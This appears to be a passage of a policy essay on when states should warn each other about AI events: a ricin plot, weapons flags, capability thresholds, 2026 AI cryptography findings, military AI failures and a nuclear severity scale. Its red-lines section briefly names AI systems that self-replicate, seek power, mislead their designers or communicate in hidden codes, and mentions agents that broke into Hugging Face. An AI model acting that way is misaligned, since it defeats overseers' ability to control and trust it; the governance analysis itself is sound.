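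That May, the same agency did allege misuse of an AI platform in another case, the November 2025 car bombing in Delhi (Shrivastava, 2026, *NIA chargesheet reveals abuse of AI platform for ‘terror engineering’*). Its silence about AI in the ricin case is therefore a slight reason to think that AI mattered little there. The Delhi allegation came six months after the bombing, which shows how late such evidence can become public.

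If the press reports are right, the ricin case meets the first test, because the doctor used AI. Whether it gave him material help is unknown. He had medical training and instructions from his handler, and poisons such as ricin are common in the literature of the group he allegedly worked for, according to ThePrint. The case almost certainly fails the third test. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, cites a count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents starting in the late 1970s, long before chatbots could offer help. None caused mass casualties.

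Gomez and colleagues discard the case because nobody had confirmed a link to AI, but they would escalate it immediately if someone confirmed that AI had helped produce the toxin. Discarding it seems premature, because their own procedure keeps a case open when confidence in a "no" is low, and they raise the idea of a "hold for investigation" status for suspected weapons cases like this one.

India had too little evidence for a formal AI notification in November 2025. But it had good reason to alert the US government informally, because OpenAI's records might have shown within days how much ChatGPT had helped the doctor. India could have withdrawn the alert if he had received only basic facts, but other states would have needed to know if ChatGPT had corrected his mistakes. Police and companies are reluctant to share a suspect's conversations, as Gomez and colleagues note, so states should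 be able to share their conclusions without the transcripts. They should share information about the handlers and their network through counter-terrorism channels, whether or not AI was involved.

### A warning before any attack

A developer may discover that its AI system helped someone with a weapon before police have identified a suspect. Such help is one of the events that Gomez and colleagues would escalate without proof of harm, if it amounts to "expert-level assistance".

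An automated flag alone is not enough to justify warning other states. Suppose a service has 100 million users, ten of whom are seriously trying to make a weapon. Its monitor catches all ten but also wrongly flags one in every 100,000 of the others, or about 1,000 people. Only about one flag in 100 is then real, and a thousand warnings would overwhelm any channel between governments. If human experts review the flags, keep the ten real ones and dismiss 99 per cent of the false alarms, a government is left with about 20 cases, half of them real, that it could warn others about.

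The reviewers should ask whether the model gave material help and whether the user may be trying to act on it, because many people who ask about dangerous biology are students, doctors or novelists. If only the developer's own testers obtained the help, no attacker is known to have it, and the finding should count as evidence of a dangerous capability.

A suspicious user may live in any country. The developer's government should tell the state where the user appears to be, because police there can find out whether the person has a laboratory. The developer's government should identify the user only to that state, and carefully even then, because some governments would use an accusation of terrorism against a dissident. Other states need a warning, which can leave out the user's name, if the user's location is unknown or if the model's safeguards failed in a way that others could exploit.

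The main obstacle is that the developer's government may never hear of the case. Because the Californian and EU triggers mostly require harm, a developer that discovers such help before an attack may have no duty to report it. Leaving the decision to companies is risky. In another of Gomez and colleagues' test cases, a school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026, OpenAI's systems had flagged violent conversations with the attacker, but the company allegedly didn't alert the police because the case had not met its internal threshold. States that want warnings about weapons before an attack will first have to require their own developers to report expert-reviewed cases to them, probably within a day of the review.

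## Should a jump in AI capability be notified before any harm?

Developers sometimes find a dangerous ability in their own tests before anyone has misused it. For example, they might find that a new model can break into well-defended computers without help. A duty to tell other states could start when a model crosses a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability that a developer or government set in advance. It could instead start when a model crosses a red line, meaning an ability that states have agreed no AI system may have, or when a model is far more capable than its developer forecast.

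A jump in capability can cross a set threshold without being a surprise, or be a surprise without crossing one. A model that hacks exactly as well as its developer predicted may do the first. The second may happen when a model is unexpectedly good at mathematics, if nobody has set a threshold for that skill.

### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

A developer first sets a threshold by describing an ability that would make serious harm much easier, and the safeguards that a model with that ability would need. It then tests its models during and after training. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must add the safeguards, such as tighter security for the weights, before going further. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all made some commitment to pause if they can't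 provide adequate safeguards.

Companies define their thresholds differently. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a "High" level for abilities that make existing routes to severe harm easier and a "Critical" level for abilities that open new ones. Models at the High level need safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level also need them during development. Anthropic's 2025 policy tied its thresholds to numbered safety levels and had no formal threshold for hacking, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind both did.

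The companies also differed in whom they promised to tell. Anthropic promised to notify the US government when a model needed more than its basic protections. Google DeepMind said it would aim to inform appropriate authorities if a model posed a material risk to public safety that safeguards had not dealt with. Neither promise mentioned foreign governments.

In September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would have access to its strongest hacking abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Other governments could read this in the press, so they would learn more from a notification about an unreleased model whose developer has announced nothing.

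States shouldn't simply adopt the companies' thresholds, because a company could then avoid a notification by rewriting its own policy. They would also have to limit the duty to the first model that crosses each threshold, since later models will nearly always cross it too. Without this limit, if five developers each released four models a year and every model crossed the thresholds for three kinds of danger, states would have to send 60 notifications a year, nearly all about abilities the recipients already knew about.

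### What experts want companies to report

In autumn 2024, Schuett and colleagues, from the University of Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI, invited 379 experts to give their views on thresholds. 166 took part, and about 116 answered the questions on notification. They rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for whether a company should tell the authorities when a model crosses each type of threshold.

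| What the model crosses | Tell an independent public body | Tell the government |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold for training computation | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| A capability threshold | 1.16 | 1.04 |
| A red line | 1.35 | 1.26 |

The survey defined a red line as an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards, whereas a capability threshold took safeguards into account. This probably explains why support for reporting was strongest for red lines. Experts in private companies were much less supportive of telling a public body about a capability threshold (0.50) than experts elsewhere (1.33). Companies would have to do the reporting, so this reluctance matters more than its share of the average suggests.

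The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). They also worried that companies might play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44) and that current tests of models are too limited (1.21). Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. The survey is good evidence that experts want companies to report to their own authorities, but it doesn't show whether they want other countries to be told, because none of its 98 statements was about that.

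### Who has proposed red lines?

In March 2024 Western and Chinese scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings on catastrophic risks, proposed five red lines. These would rule out AI systems that:

- can copy or improve themselves unless people have expressly agreed and taken part
- act to gain undue power or influence
- give substantial help with designing weapons of mass destruction
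- can launch cyberattacks on their own that do serious financial damage or comparable harm
- can reliably mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross the other lines

The agents that broke into Hugging Face arguably showed that models can cross the fourth line. A reluctant government could still dispute whether the losses would be "serious", or say that the third line requires more than "substantial" help. Officials would have to interpret even red lines as they interpret any vague standard.

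The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched around the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. Governments don't appear to have done so. In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed possible red lines at the Athens Roundtable in London. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* describes red lines that had notable support there but not full consensus, including bans on models that update their own weights while running and on models that can communicate with each other in hidden codes. The participants also wanted milestones for rapid gains in ability that would trigger stricter controls, but did not define them. One difficulty was that developers already use AI to improve AI, so any limit would look arbitrary.

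None of these three proposals sets out a duty for states to tell each other when a model crosses a threshold. The Future Society's proposal comes closest, calling for monitoring and response across borders, but it mainly concerns incidents. A later statement from the International Dialogues, in September 2024, asked national AI safety authorities to agree on disclosures and incident reporting.

This omission is surprising because a red line is the easiest case for a warning. A developer whose model crosses a capability threshold can reply that its safeguards are working, but not if states have agreed that no safeguard is enough. States would have to agree on the line first, though, and making a notification duty depend on that agreement could delay the duty for years.

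### Surprise as a trigger

An unexpected jump in capability can reveal a danger that nobody thought to list. The developer's plans may also be inadequate, because the developer prepared its safeguards for a weaker model.

Officials can use surprise as a trigger only if they have a forecast made before the test. A developer could tell its government what range of results it expects from a new model, and report any result above that range. Even good forecasts would produce many reports. If a developer tests 40 abilities, and each result has a one-in-20 chance of exceeding its forecast range, each model will produce two surprises on average. If only four of those abilities are dangerous, developers will see an average of one relevant surprise for every five models, few enough for experts to examine.

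The developer can also avoid surprises by forecasting that its model will be able to do almost anything, so a government testing body should make its own forecasts. An ability that surprises one company may also not be new, because a rival may have reached it months earlier without disclosing it. A surprise is therefore a good trigger for a company's report to its own government, but before that government warns others, someone should establish what the new ability would let people do.

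### Why benchmark scores would trigger too many warnings

Benchmarks, or standard tests of AI models, provide the most convenient numbers for a trigger. ARC-AGI-3, for example, puts a model in unfamiliar, game-like environments where it must work out the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70 per cent on the standard setup, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported 79 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

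If states had to warn each other whenever the record rose by another 10 percentage points, this one test could have produced seven warnings in eight months. Twenty tests whose records rose as fast would produce about four a week. The recipients could do nothing with these warnings, because they couldn't tell from a high score in a puzzle game what needs protecting.

Raising the trigger to 50 points would reduce the number of warnings without making them more useful. Scores also depend on how testers run the model. Astra scored 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, 30 points more than on the standard one, so a developer could cross or avoid a threshold by choosing its setup. Once a model reaches 100 per cent, the test can't measure further progress.

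### Measuring what an ability changes

A better trigger would depend on the **real-world effect** of an ability. Researchers can measure this with trials like the one that gave AI to beginners in a biology laboratory, and participants at the Athens Roundtable recommended such studies for measuring manipulation. Experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey gave only moderate support (0.61) to basing capability thresholds on these studies. The studies are slow, and their results soon go out of date. For hacking, a quicker test is to let a model attack real, well-defended systems with their owners' permission. Both kinds of evidence are better for confirming a danger than for giving the first warning.

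**Automation of AI research** matters because it shortens the time everyone has to prepare. If an advance would take 24 months at the current pace, and AI makes research four times as fast, other states have six months. But only the developer can see how fast its research is going, and even it has to guess how fast the work would have gone without AI. Foreign governments also have little they can fix in response. They could bring forward their own safety work, but they might just as easily tell their companies to hurry. Regular meetings between officials are a better place to share this information than an emergency channel.

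The most useful measure is the **loss of a defence that others rely on**, such as a form of encryption or a common method of isolating AI agents. A warning lets the recipient replace the defence. It is due if the replacement would take longer than attackers need to defeat the existing defence.

Encryption needs an earlier warning, because an attacker can store messages today and read them once the encryption fails. The cryptographer Michele Mosca put this in a simple inequality. A state is in trouble if

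S + M > B

where S is how many years its secrets must stay secret, M is how many years it needs to change its encryption, and B is how many years remain until someone can break the old kind. If medical records must stay private for ten years and the change takes four, the state needs to know about any attack that could become practical within 14 years. A trigger limited to "imminent" dangers would leave it uninformed for most of that time.

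### The cryptography findings of 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks on cryptographic algorithms that its researchers had found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other worked against a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), neither attack affected any system in operation, so publishing them carried little risk.

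Anthropic and OpenAI reported more dangerous findings in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They did not disclose the vulnerable algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and moved the replacement of their own encryption, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

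*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) says the private conversations began in the summer. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption as a whole but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Those told included the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and also protects sensitive American networks.

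On 2 December, the NSA and two other US bodies publicly warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems "currently in use", but said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to the new standards. In its guidance, the NSA listed several methods to remove, including some that websites commonly use, but did not say that anyone had weakened them.

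Accounts differ on whether the government also tried to stop the research. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause it and leave further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, and says intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. By 8 December the NSA was disputing these reports, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs*. In their joint statement, the companies don't mention a pause, and they endorse the view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

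At least one foreign government got a private warning. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, said on 3 December that his agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but didn't say when the warning had arrived.

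EU governments seem to have been less well informed. Zerkalo (2026), an Azerbaijani news site, cites a Politico report that they worried that Washington was not giving them full information. *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* (Claessens, 2026) reports that the European Commission said it shared the American concerns and that German authorities did not rule out shorter deadlines for changing encryption. Both reactions came after the public warning. Neither the United States nor China appears to have said publicly that Washington warned Beijing.

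| Possible trigger | Did the findings meet it? |
|---|---|
| Developer's capability threshold | Unclear, since the joint statement mentions none |
| Red lines from the International Dialogues | Probably not, since finding a mathematical weakness is not a cyberattack |
| Surprise | Yes, on VandeHei's account, from the summer |
| Loss of a shared defence | Yes for secrets that must last many years, once experts had confirmed the findings |

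Britain wants its highest-priority systems to have new encryption by the end of 2030, about four years away. By Mosca's inequality, any secret that must last another decade was already at risk if an attack could become practical by 2040. Britain therefore had good reason to want the news early, as did governments outside America's closest intelligence partners, even though Whitehouse agreed that there was no immediate threat.

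### Would early warnings do more harm than good?

A government that learns a rival has made a large advance in AI may cut safety work to catch up. This is a serious objection to announcing that a company has automated its research, but a weaker one to announcing that a defence has failed, because the state giving the warning can name the defence without describing the model that defeated it. In the cryptography case, that state could have told others which algorithms to replace first.

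That advice also carries a risk, because even a short warning shows attackers where to look. Whitehouse expected only national security agencies, not criminals, to be able to exploit the discovery, so a warning to other governments would reach the organisations most capable of using it. But the NSA says adversaries already collect encrypted messages to read later, so delaying a warning gives them time to collect more. The sender can reduce the risk by listing several algorithms to replace, as the NSA's guidance did, and by keeping the method secret.

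Governments can also warn in much broader terms. In June 2026 allied intelligence agencies said publicly that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems might be months away, and told company boards to make sure their defences would work in a real incident, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Such a statement reveals almost nothing to attackers, but defenders can't use it to decide which protections to replace.

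Premature warnings could also exhaust the recipients' patience. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the danger in early December. Two days before the government's warning, Anthropic had published an unrelated, theoretical attack on the newer encryption standards, and there were rumours that AI was close to solving a famous mathematical problem with consequences for encryption. Bitcoin fell sharply. This confusion is a stronger argument for specific, confidential warnings than for silence, because governments that had received one could have told their citizens which rumours to ignore.

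The agency deciding whether to warn may also benefit from the weakness. *The US encryption push unnerves Europe's cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026) reports that European officials and researchers fear having to rely on US intelligence agencies to judge the security of European infrastructure. A code-breaking agency has an obvious reason to keep foreign governments on weak encryption a little longer. A duty to notify would make a long delay harder to defend if it were discovered, though it wouldn't remove the temptation.

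The worry that a duty to report discourages testing is stronger for capability jumps, because developers may expect a report to end their research. States should therefore keep the duty to notify separate from any decision to restrict the research.

Most of these objections are weaker if the warning comes after safeguards are in place. The developer would first tell its own government, lock down the findings and secure the model, while government experts checked the result. The government would then tell other states which defence is failing, how soon they need to replace it and what to use instead. If a model had crossed a capability threshold, the government could describe the dangerous ability and the safeguards that work against it, which would help foreign developers who are likely to reach the same level within months.

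A rule that lets a government warn others "after safeguards" needs a time limit, or the government could wait indefinitely for perfect ones. Thirty days from the developer's report would probably be enough for a first confidential warning. In the cryptography case, if the companies did begin reporting in the summer, the public warning came several months later. The government should warn sooner if someone may have stolen the findings, if the safeguards fail, or if a second laboratory independently makes the same discovery. Since two American companies can each find such weaknesses, a laboratory in another country may soon be able to find them too.

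## Which military AI failures should be notified?

When an autonomous weapon hits another country's ship by mistake, that country can see the damage but doesn't know whether anyone ordered the strike. Whether it shoots back may depend on that. A warning about a military failure is therefore mainly meant to show that the act was unintended.

Civilian AI laws offer no guidance on which military failures to notify. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and Gomez and colleagues left military cases out of the framework they tested. A government should at least learn of a military failure faster than a company's failure, because the armed forces are part of the state.

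Human crews make such mistakes too, but *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explains why autonomy makes them harder to interpret. An autonomous system may do exactly what its programmers specified and still do something no commander wanted. If it has lost its radio link, nobody can recall it, even after political leaders agree to a ceasefire. The report also argued that machines could not follow broad guidance, such as an order to defend a border without starting a war. The models of 2026 follow such guidance better, but the other side still can't tell from a shot whether a person intended it.

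### What is an unintended engagement?

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets". This includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The definition also covers a weapon that works perfectly but picks a target nobody intended. A separate definition of "failure" covers any actual or perceived loss of function, including one caused by human error, jamming, decoys or enemy hacking.

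Intention is a good basis for a trigger because commanders usually know at once whether they meant to hit something, while the cause can take months to establish. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar. The jet did not answer the battery's electronic identification check, and the Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired. The following year, a British board of inquiry blamed several factors, including the Patriot's broad criteria for recognising such missiles, a probable fault in the jet's identification equipment and the battery's poor communications with its headquarters.

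A person fired that missile, so a trigger limited to weapons that act without human approval would not have applied, even though the crew relied on the machine's mistaken classification. Britain needed no diplomatic warning, since its forces were fighting alongside the Americans. But if the jet had been Iranian, Iran might have taken its loss for the start of an attack. The United States could have told Iran within the hour that it was not attacking, even though the cause was not published until a year later.

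The American definition of an "unintended engagement" is still too narrow for a duty to warn, because it requires a use of force. It doesn't cover an armed drone that strays over a border without firing, but the country it enters may shoot it down or retaliate.

### The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents

The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem with nuclear weapons. In September 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised "or any other unexplained incident" involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. The word "unexplained" matters most, because it requires a government to notify the other before it knows what went wrong. Since the detonation need only be "possible", the government also can't wait for an explosion. The state that owns the weapon must also try to make it harmless or destroy it.

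Another article requires each side to notify the other when its missile-warning system detects unidentified objects or there are signs of interference with the system, if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. For other unexplained nuclear incidents, either side may send information or ask for it. China is not a party to the agreement.

This wording has a gap that matters for AI. In November 1979 data from a training exercise got into the computers of the North American air-defence command, and they displayed a large Soviet missile attack. American fighters took off before officers established that there was no attack. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, later complained to President Carter. Arguably the agreement had not required a warning, since the system had detected no object and nobody had interfered with it. For the same reason, the agreement might not require a warning if an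 AI system mistook ordinary data for an attack.

The agreement also leaves the sender to judge whether an event "could create a risk" of war. A modern version could replace much of that judgement with observable facts. For example, states could promise to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained act by an armed or military AI system that reaches another state's forces, people or territory, or that the other state could mistake for preparation to attack. The duty should apply even if no one has confirmed that AI was the cause.

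### Thresholds for five kinds of failure

| Event | Notify when | No notification needed when |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon fires on the wrong target | It hits or endangers another state's forces, people or territory | It hits only the sender's own side or a partner in the same operation |
| A drone crosses a border without orders | It is armed, or its operators can't turn it back | It is unarmed and leaves at once |
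| Operators lose contact with an armed system | It has left its assigned area or missed its planned return, and could reach others | It is still following its plan |
| An AI warning system gives a false alarm | Forces have moved or gone on alert in a way the other side may notice | Staff caught the error before anyone acted |
| A system in or near nuclear command fails | The failure could cause a launch or detonation, or look like preparation for one | The failure only stops weapons from working |

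A duty to report loss of contact needs the most careful limit. Militaries build autonomous systems partly to continue missions without a radio link, so losing contact is often normal. If states had to report every lost link, they would send many useless notifications, and an enemy would learn from them when its jamming was working.

Secrecy also explains the limits on the last two rows. A government that disclosed every false alarm would show a rival how to fool its warning system, and one that disclosed a breakdown in its nuclear forces might invite an attack. The other state needs to know why bombers have just taken off, but it doesn't need to know that a missile won't launch.

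None of these thresholds requires a minimum number of deaths, because a strike that kills nobody can still look like the start of a war. The thresholds should apply in peacetime and during a crisis. Two states at war will not warn each other of stray shots, but they should still warn neutral countries.

A 24-hour notification deadline, which might suit an escaped software agent, would be far too long for a missile that is out of control. A missile flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour covers 100 kilometres in six minutes, and a message that goes through two foreign ministries will arrive after the missile does. The unit that lost control should therefore be able to warn nearby ships and aircraft directly, while its government sends the formal notification.

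### What have people proposed for AI?

Horowitz and Scharre suggest an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies to avoid dangerous encounters at sea. States would agree on how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near each other. They could also share information about planned deployments in disputed areas and consult each other through military channels when questions arose, possibly over a hotline for handling incidents in real time. Despite its name, the proposal doesn't list incidents that a state would have to report. Horowitz and Scharre offered it as an idea for further study. Their other measures, such as marking autonomous vehicles and keeping them out of certain areas, also aim to prevent incidents.

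A later study from the same think tank, CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) by Thomas Shugart, comes closer to a trigger. It recommends creating ways to indicate that an uncrewed ship or aircraft is out of control. Crewed ships that can't manoeuvre already show two red lights, one above the other. Such a signal reaches the people at risk of a collision within seconds. But it would not alert a distant government to a drone heading for its coast, and a machine whose software has failed may not send it, so the operator would still need to give notice.

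Shugart would also let either side exempt its uncrewed systems at any time from every measure except the ban on carrying nuclear weapons. This exemption may make the package easier to accept, but allowing one for notification would be a serious mistake, because governments would be most likely to use it in a crisis. Shugart warns that the advantage of striking first could make a clash between the American and Chinese navies escalate very quickly.

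Few people have worked on this. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to the think tank to study the incidents agreement. One participant at a related workshop believed that people had spent more hours on such measures for autonomous systems that day than in all the time before.

### Geneva and Shenzhen

The main UN talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under a convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would require states to have "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate, report and act on incidents that may have broken humanitarian law. The reporting would stay inside the state. The requirement would not cover an accident that broke no law, though a rival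 could misread it just as easily. The draft also covers only weapons that identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention, so it would exclude AI warning systems and probably the Patriot battery of 2003.

Even this clause seems to have gone too far for some governments. In early September 2026 the chair shortened what was probably the same paragraph and said it now kept the essence "without dictating or interfering in internal matters", according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). If states resist a common rule on investigating their own accidents, they will be even more resistant to a duty to tell their rivals about them.

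The experts adopted their text on 4 September. The chair's summary, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, covers human control, risk reduction and accountability but mentions no duty to notify. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants a binding treaty, had not asked for such a duty either. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks.

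On 21 November the convention's members agreed to give experts two more years to develop rules, but left open whether the rules would be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition, while Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. The decision does not appear to require states to report incidents. A government that wants such a duty has until 2028 to propose one there.

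Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement doesn't mention incidents either, and the understanding may even discourage warnings. If a government has promised that humans will decide, it can't report that a machine fired by itself without admitting that it broke its promise. The two countries could avoid this by agreeing not to treat a prompt notice as proof of a breach. Their planned memorandum on military crisis communication would be a good place for this agreement, since it is also meant to prevent crises between the two armed forces, according to ABC News.

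### Could a state disguise an attack as a malfunction?

A government could deliberately strike a rival's radar station and then send a notification blaming a software fault. If the rival believed it, the attacker would escape retaliation. If rivals learned to expect this trick, they would ignore honest notifications too.

Suppose one in ten apparent accidents is a disguised attack. Honest governments send a notice 95 per cent of the time, and attackers send a false one 90 per cent of the time. A victim that receives a notice should lower its estimate of the probability that the strike was deliberate from 10 to about 9.5 per cent. The notice is almost useless as evidence because an attacker loses nothing by sending a false one.

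The result is different if the notice has to come with actions that an attacker would dislike, such as giving the weapon's position and course, allowing the other side to destroy it and grounding every system of the same type. If only 10 per cent of attackers would take these actions, and honest governments would take them 95 per cent of the time, the estimated probability of an attack falls to about 1 per cent when a government takes them and rises to 67 per cent when it does not. The 1971 agreement's duty to make the weapon harmless works in a similar way.

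The notice should also be easy to check. Shugart points out that outsiders can observe where an uncrewed system is and how it moves, but can't readily tell whether software or a remote operator controls it. A state is therefore more convincing if it gives its drone's position and permits others to shoot it down than if it says the AI was responsible.

Poland's experience in September 2025 suggests a warning can help even when the recipient rejects the explanation. When about 20 Russian drones entered the country, Belarus had warned that drones were on their way and said jamming had sent them off course. Polish leaders did not believe the incursion was an accident, but the head of Poland's armed forces called the warning helpful.

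The other half of the objection is that governments won't admit failure. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and hurt nobody. Pakistan announced this the next day, and India acknowledged it a day later. India first attributed the launch to a technical malfunction, but months later it blamed officers who had not followed procedures and dismissed three of them. A notice that didn't have to give a cause would have been easier to send quickly, and India would not have had to correct it.

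The usual reply is that governments suffer for staying silent or lying, but how much they suffer depends on what others expect. Iran denied for three days that it had shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, and when it admitted this, it faced protests at home and even less trust abroad. India, however, suffered little for its two days of silence. In the example above, if only half of honest governments gave the full notice, its absence would raise the victim's suspicion from 10 per cent to about 17 per cent, instead of to 67 per cent. A duty to notify would therefore be weakest in its first years, before governments were in the habit of notifying. They could build the habit with minor cases, such as unarmed drones that drift across a border, where an admission would do them almost no harm.

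## Can the nuclear severity scale be adapted to AI?

A government that receives a warning will want to know at once how bad the event is. Since 1990, nuclear regulators have been able to rate events from 0 to 7 on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). Parts of this scale would work well for AI. But the IAEA intended it to tell the public how serious an event was, and a government deciding how to protect itself also needs to know what may happen next.

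### How INES works

Experts brought together by the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed the scale, drawing on earlier French and Japanese ones. IAEA's *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) calls Levels 1 to 3 "incidents" and Levels 4 to 7 "accidents", and puts events without safety significance at Level 0. The designers wanted each level to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Officials consider up to three areas:

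- **People and the environment:** how much radiation people received, and how much radioactive material escaped
- **Barriers and controls:** damage inside a major nuclear site, such as melted fuel that stays within the containment building
- **Defence in depth:** safety provisions that failed, even if others prevented any harm

The table gives simplified versions of the main criteria, based on the IAEA leaflet *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*. A millisievert is a thousandth of a sievert, a unit of radiation dose.

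| Level | People and the environment | Barriers and controls | Defence in depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7: major accident | Major release with widespread effects | – | – |
| 6: serious accident | Significant release | – | – |
| 5: accident with wider consequences | Limited release, or several deaths | Severe damage to a reactor core | – |
| 4: accident with local consequences | Minor release, or at least one death | Over 0.1 per cent of the core's radioactive material escapes from the fuel | – |
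| 3: serious incident | Burns or other non-fatal injuries | Over 1 sievert an hour in a working area | Near accident with no safety provisions left, or theft of a highly radioactive source |
| 2: incident | Over 10 millisieverts to a member of the public | Over 50 millisieverts an hour in a working area | Significant failure of safety provisions |
| 1: anomaly | – | – | Minor problems with safety components |

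An event's rating is the highest level it reaches in any of the three areas. Failed safety provisions alone can't raise the rating above Level 3, because they only make an accident more likely. Damage that stays inside the site can't raise it above Level 5.

Officials rate large releases by how much radioactive material escaped, rather than by the doses people received. A good evacuation keeps doses low, so a rating based on doses could make a serious accident look minor. To compare different materials, they convert each amount into an equivalent amount of iodine-131. One terabecquerel of caesium-137 counts as 40 of iodine-131, and one of plutonium-239 counts as 10,000. Level 5 starts at about 500 terabecquerels of iodine-131, Level 6 at about 5,000 and Level 7 at about 50,000.

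To rate a near miss, officials ask what the worst outcome could have been and count the independent safety layers that remained to prevent it. In one of the manual's examples, a container of highly radioactive waste entered a cell while the shield doors were open, because all the systems meant to prevent this had failed. Staff noticed and closed the doors before anyone received an extra dose. The worst outcome would have been a fatal dose, and one layer remained, a permit system that required everyone entering to wear a radiation alarm, so the event was rated Level 2. Officials can sometimes add a level if one fault disabled several layers or if the event revealed a poor safety culture.

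### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania is rated Level 5. One of the manual's worked examples closely matches the accident, though it doesn't name the plant. A valve failure cut the supply of water that carried heat away from the reactor, and closed valves kept the emergency pumps from replacing it. Another valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought there was still enough water and turned off the emergency injection pumps. More than 10 per cent of the fuel melted, but the containment building held.

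The accident rates zero for its effect on people and the environment, because the highest possible dose outside the site was 0.8 millisieverts and workers stayed well below their yearly limit. It rates Level 5 for barriers and controls, because more than a few per cent of the fuel melted. Officials don't need to work out the rating for defence in depth, since it can't exceed 3. The final rating is the highest of the three, so the accident is Level 5 despite the zero for people and the environment.

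Fukushima was much harder to rate. After the tsunami of 11 March 2011, the plant lost power to its cooling systems and instruments. The IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale* (2014) reconstructs what officials could have concluded in the first days. The loss of cooling meant at least Level 3. The state of the fuel could have meant any level from 0 to 5, and the size of the release any level from 0 to 7, so officials could honestly have rated the accident only as "between 3 and 7".

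On 18 March 2011 the Japanese authorities provisionally rated three damaged reactors at Fukushima Daiichi at Level 5 each and a fourth unit at Level 3. World Nuclear News' *Fukushima moved to Level 7* (2011) counts eight ratings for Daiichi and the neighbouring Daini plant in the days after the tsunami. On 12 April the regulator replaced the three Level 5 ratings with a single Level 7, according to the IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011).

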